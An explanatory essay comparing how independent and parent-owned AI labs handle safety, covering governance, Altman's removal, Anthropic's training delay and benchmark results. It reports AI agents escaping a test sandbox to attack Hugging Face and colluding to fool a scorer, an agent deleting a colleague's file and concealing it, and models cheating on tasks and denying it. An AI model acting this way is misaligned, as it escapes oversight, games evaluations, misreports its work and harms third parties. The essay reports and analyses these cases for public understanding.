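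The evidence on security is mixed. Large companies employ more specialists and run their own data centres, while Anthropic, an independent lab, admitted in November 2026 that its security did not yet meet the standard it wanted for its next model. But large companies have had breaches too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets. Chinese hackers read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, and a government review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". That same year, the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. None of these breaches exposed the weights of a closed frontier model, so large companies may still guard those better.

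A lab also has to keep its own models from escaping. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. The incident counts against OpenAI's precautions, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a parent company would have taken better ones.

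Fear of scandal once held Google back, but not for long after a smaller company released a rival product. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA before ChatGPT came out, but let only a limited number of people try it. In December 2022 Jeff Dean told employees that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Three months later Google opened a chatbot, Bard, to the public.

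Companies also tend to suffer scandals over mistakes that everyone can see. In February 2024 Google's image generator drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War, and Google stopped it from drawing people about three weeks after launch. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is much harder for the public to see before somebody uses it. A disaster might cost Google more money than Anthropic, but it would probably be a greater threat to Anthropic, which sells little except its models and depends on a reputation for being careful.

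### The case against it

Critics of in-house labs argue that these labs have no legal purpose of their own, that their risks and finances can't be distinguished from the group's, and that the parent company puts products and contracts before caution.

Nobody can go to court to enforce Google DeepMind's mission. Whether this matters depends on what a legal purpose achieves at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have one.

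The complaint about finances was weak while those two labs were private. They did not have to publish full accounts, whereas DeepMind's British company published accounts that anyone could read, though they contained little useful information. But Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and must now report its results every quarter and describe the risks that matter to its investors. Alphabet has the same duty, but only for the group as a whole. A safety failure that cost $1 billion to fix would be about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, so Alphabet might never have to mention it.

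A parent company's other businesses influence its lab, but independent labs also face commercial pressure from their own products and customers. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also accepted Pentagon terms that Anthropic refused. A lab whose only revenue comes from its models may be even more tempted to put sales first. A parent company is more vulnerable in one way, because an angry government or customer can threaten its other businesses as well.

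### How OpenAI and Anthropic are built

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a business, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation and the non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

At the time of the restructuring, the foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation controls the corporation through a separate right to appoint and dismiss its directors. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own tests. When directors decide safety questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not shareholders' returns.

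The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained these terms before they allowed the restructuring. OpenAI therefore has to answer to public officials about its mission, unlike Google DeepMind. The terms have an obvious weakness, because nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began and would often be checking their own decisions.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic phased in this right over several years. The trustees cannot veto a model release themselves. If they objected to one, they would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had chosen.

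Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. That matters more now that people can buy the shares simply to make money. But the listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue directors who they think have ignored the company's public benefit. Under Delaware law, they normally need 2% of the shares to bring a case, which at Anthropic would cost tens of billions of dollars. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. A court would probably still defer to directors who had considered the matter honestly, and people without shares cannot sue on this ground.

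### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board had full legal authority to do this, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest, and was willing to hire their colleagues too. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive a mass departure. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

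The evidence that the episode was a fight over safety, as it is often described, is incomplete. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Both accounts may be partly right, because a board needs information it can trust to oversee safety, even if the immediate dispute is about something else.

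Formal oversight did badly in this test. The directors could remove the chief executive but had no way to keep the staff, without whom they would have controlled very little. They also gave employees hardly any explanation, so a better-prepared board might have done better. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they opposed a popular chief executive, since its employees own shares and could easily find work elsewhere.

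The episode suggests that a legal structure needs support from researchers or a regulator to be of much use in a crisis. It doesn't make an in-house lab look safer, because DeepMind has no independent board that could even attempt such a dismissal.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had slowed down on its own, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

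Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) and gave outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI could speed up its own development. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can still test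 ideas on smaller models, train existing models further and use the best of them to write code.

The 14-day wait might do more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained the wait while AI took over more of the research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they share its assumptions.

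Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer of 14 days so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". Amodei defends the six-week training delay as "very substantial", given that American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a fair description of Anthropic's commercial risk, but it doesn't address the complaint that the world gains only days.

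It is also unclear whether Anthropic gave up much. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell, but the evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is poor evidence of how shareholders would react to a year-long delay. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision, and there is no public sign that the trust demanded it. The delay therefore supports confidence in Anthropic's current managers more than in its legal structure.

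### Have Google, Meta or Microsoft done the same?

None of the three appears to have announced a comparable delay by early December 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Neon twelve days before Amodei's essay, and its earlier delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro was apparently not about safety. Google limited who could use Gemini 4 Argon at first, but restricting access to a finished model does not slow the training of the next one. A company could, however, postpone a training run for safety reasons without telling anyone.

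Public statements show more agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the "four biggest AI labs", presumably including Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another in September 2026. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories included Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had made chief scientist of its new lab in 2025. The statement says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it makes no exception for companies with other income.

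### Does a careful lab make others more careful?

Amodei argues that Anthropic's example improves the whole industry, an effect the company calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

The history of frontier safety frameworks gives this some support. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon came later. But the promises made at Seoul also pushed companies to publish. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since weakened their language on pausing.

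In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company leading the race to the top is also leading the race to superintelligence, which makes its rivals speed up. OpenAI's history fits this objection. Its founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, but Google dropped much of its caution in response to ChatGPT. An independent lab can therefore be more careful than an in-house lab and still make the in-house lab less careful. Amodei replies that others would build powerful AI anyway. That is almost certainly true now, but it was less obvious when these labs began.

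### How the models behave

Another way to compare the labs is to test what they release. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case reported by Faisal, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without mentioning it.

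The test has 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeats each version five times, calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, and averages the 25 shares. A score of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in many scenarios, or that it cheats every time in two and never in the rest.

Artificial Analysis uses a different measure, which it calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20, its rate is 50%.

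| Model | Company | Runs with cheating | Guesses when it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | – |
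| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | – | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two independent labs, made all seven of the models that cheated least. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google owns the lab that made both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also did worse than Neon. Differences within one company must come from something other than ownership, such as the model's size or training.

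The smaller gaps are also uncertain. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Neon's score. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the board's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its ties to AI developers are still a good reason to want a second tester, though they don't make OpenAI's result wrong.

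*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule.

Google's models do much better at not guessing when they don't know the answer, and its newest models were also among the strongest at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document. But a low guessing rate does not always mean fewer errors. Out of 100 questions, a model that knows 90 answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest makes 5 mistakes, about as many as a model that knows only 50 and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The comparison is also inexact because Artificial Analysis ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models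 at maximum effort and the Google models at a setting called high.

### Why the effect of ownership is so hard to isolate

Even perfect safety tests would not show whether having a parent company makes a lab safer. Only two independent American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are at the frontier, so one unusual company can skew the comparison. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and they hired people who shared their concerns. The resulting culture helped produce the company's legal structure. If Anthropic behaves more cautiously than Google, the cause could be its Long-Term Benefit Trust, its founders or the kind of researcher who applies there.

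The labs also differ in budgets, customers and the age of their models. Google has to run Gemini cheaply for huge numbers of people, which may partly explain the weakness of its small Flash models. Ideally, a researcher would compare the same lab before and after a change of owner, but DeepMind joined Google in 2014, long before it had a general model to test. A more recent case is xAI, which merged with SpaceX in 2026. Grok's poor score came after the merger, but Elon Musk controlled both companies before and after it.
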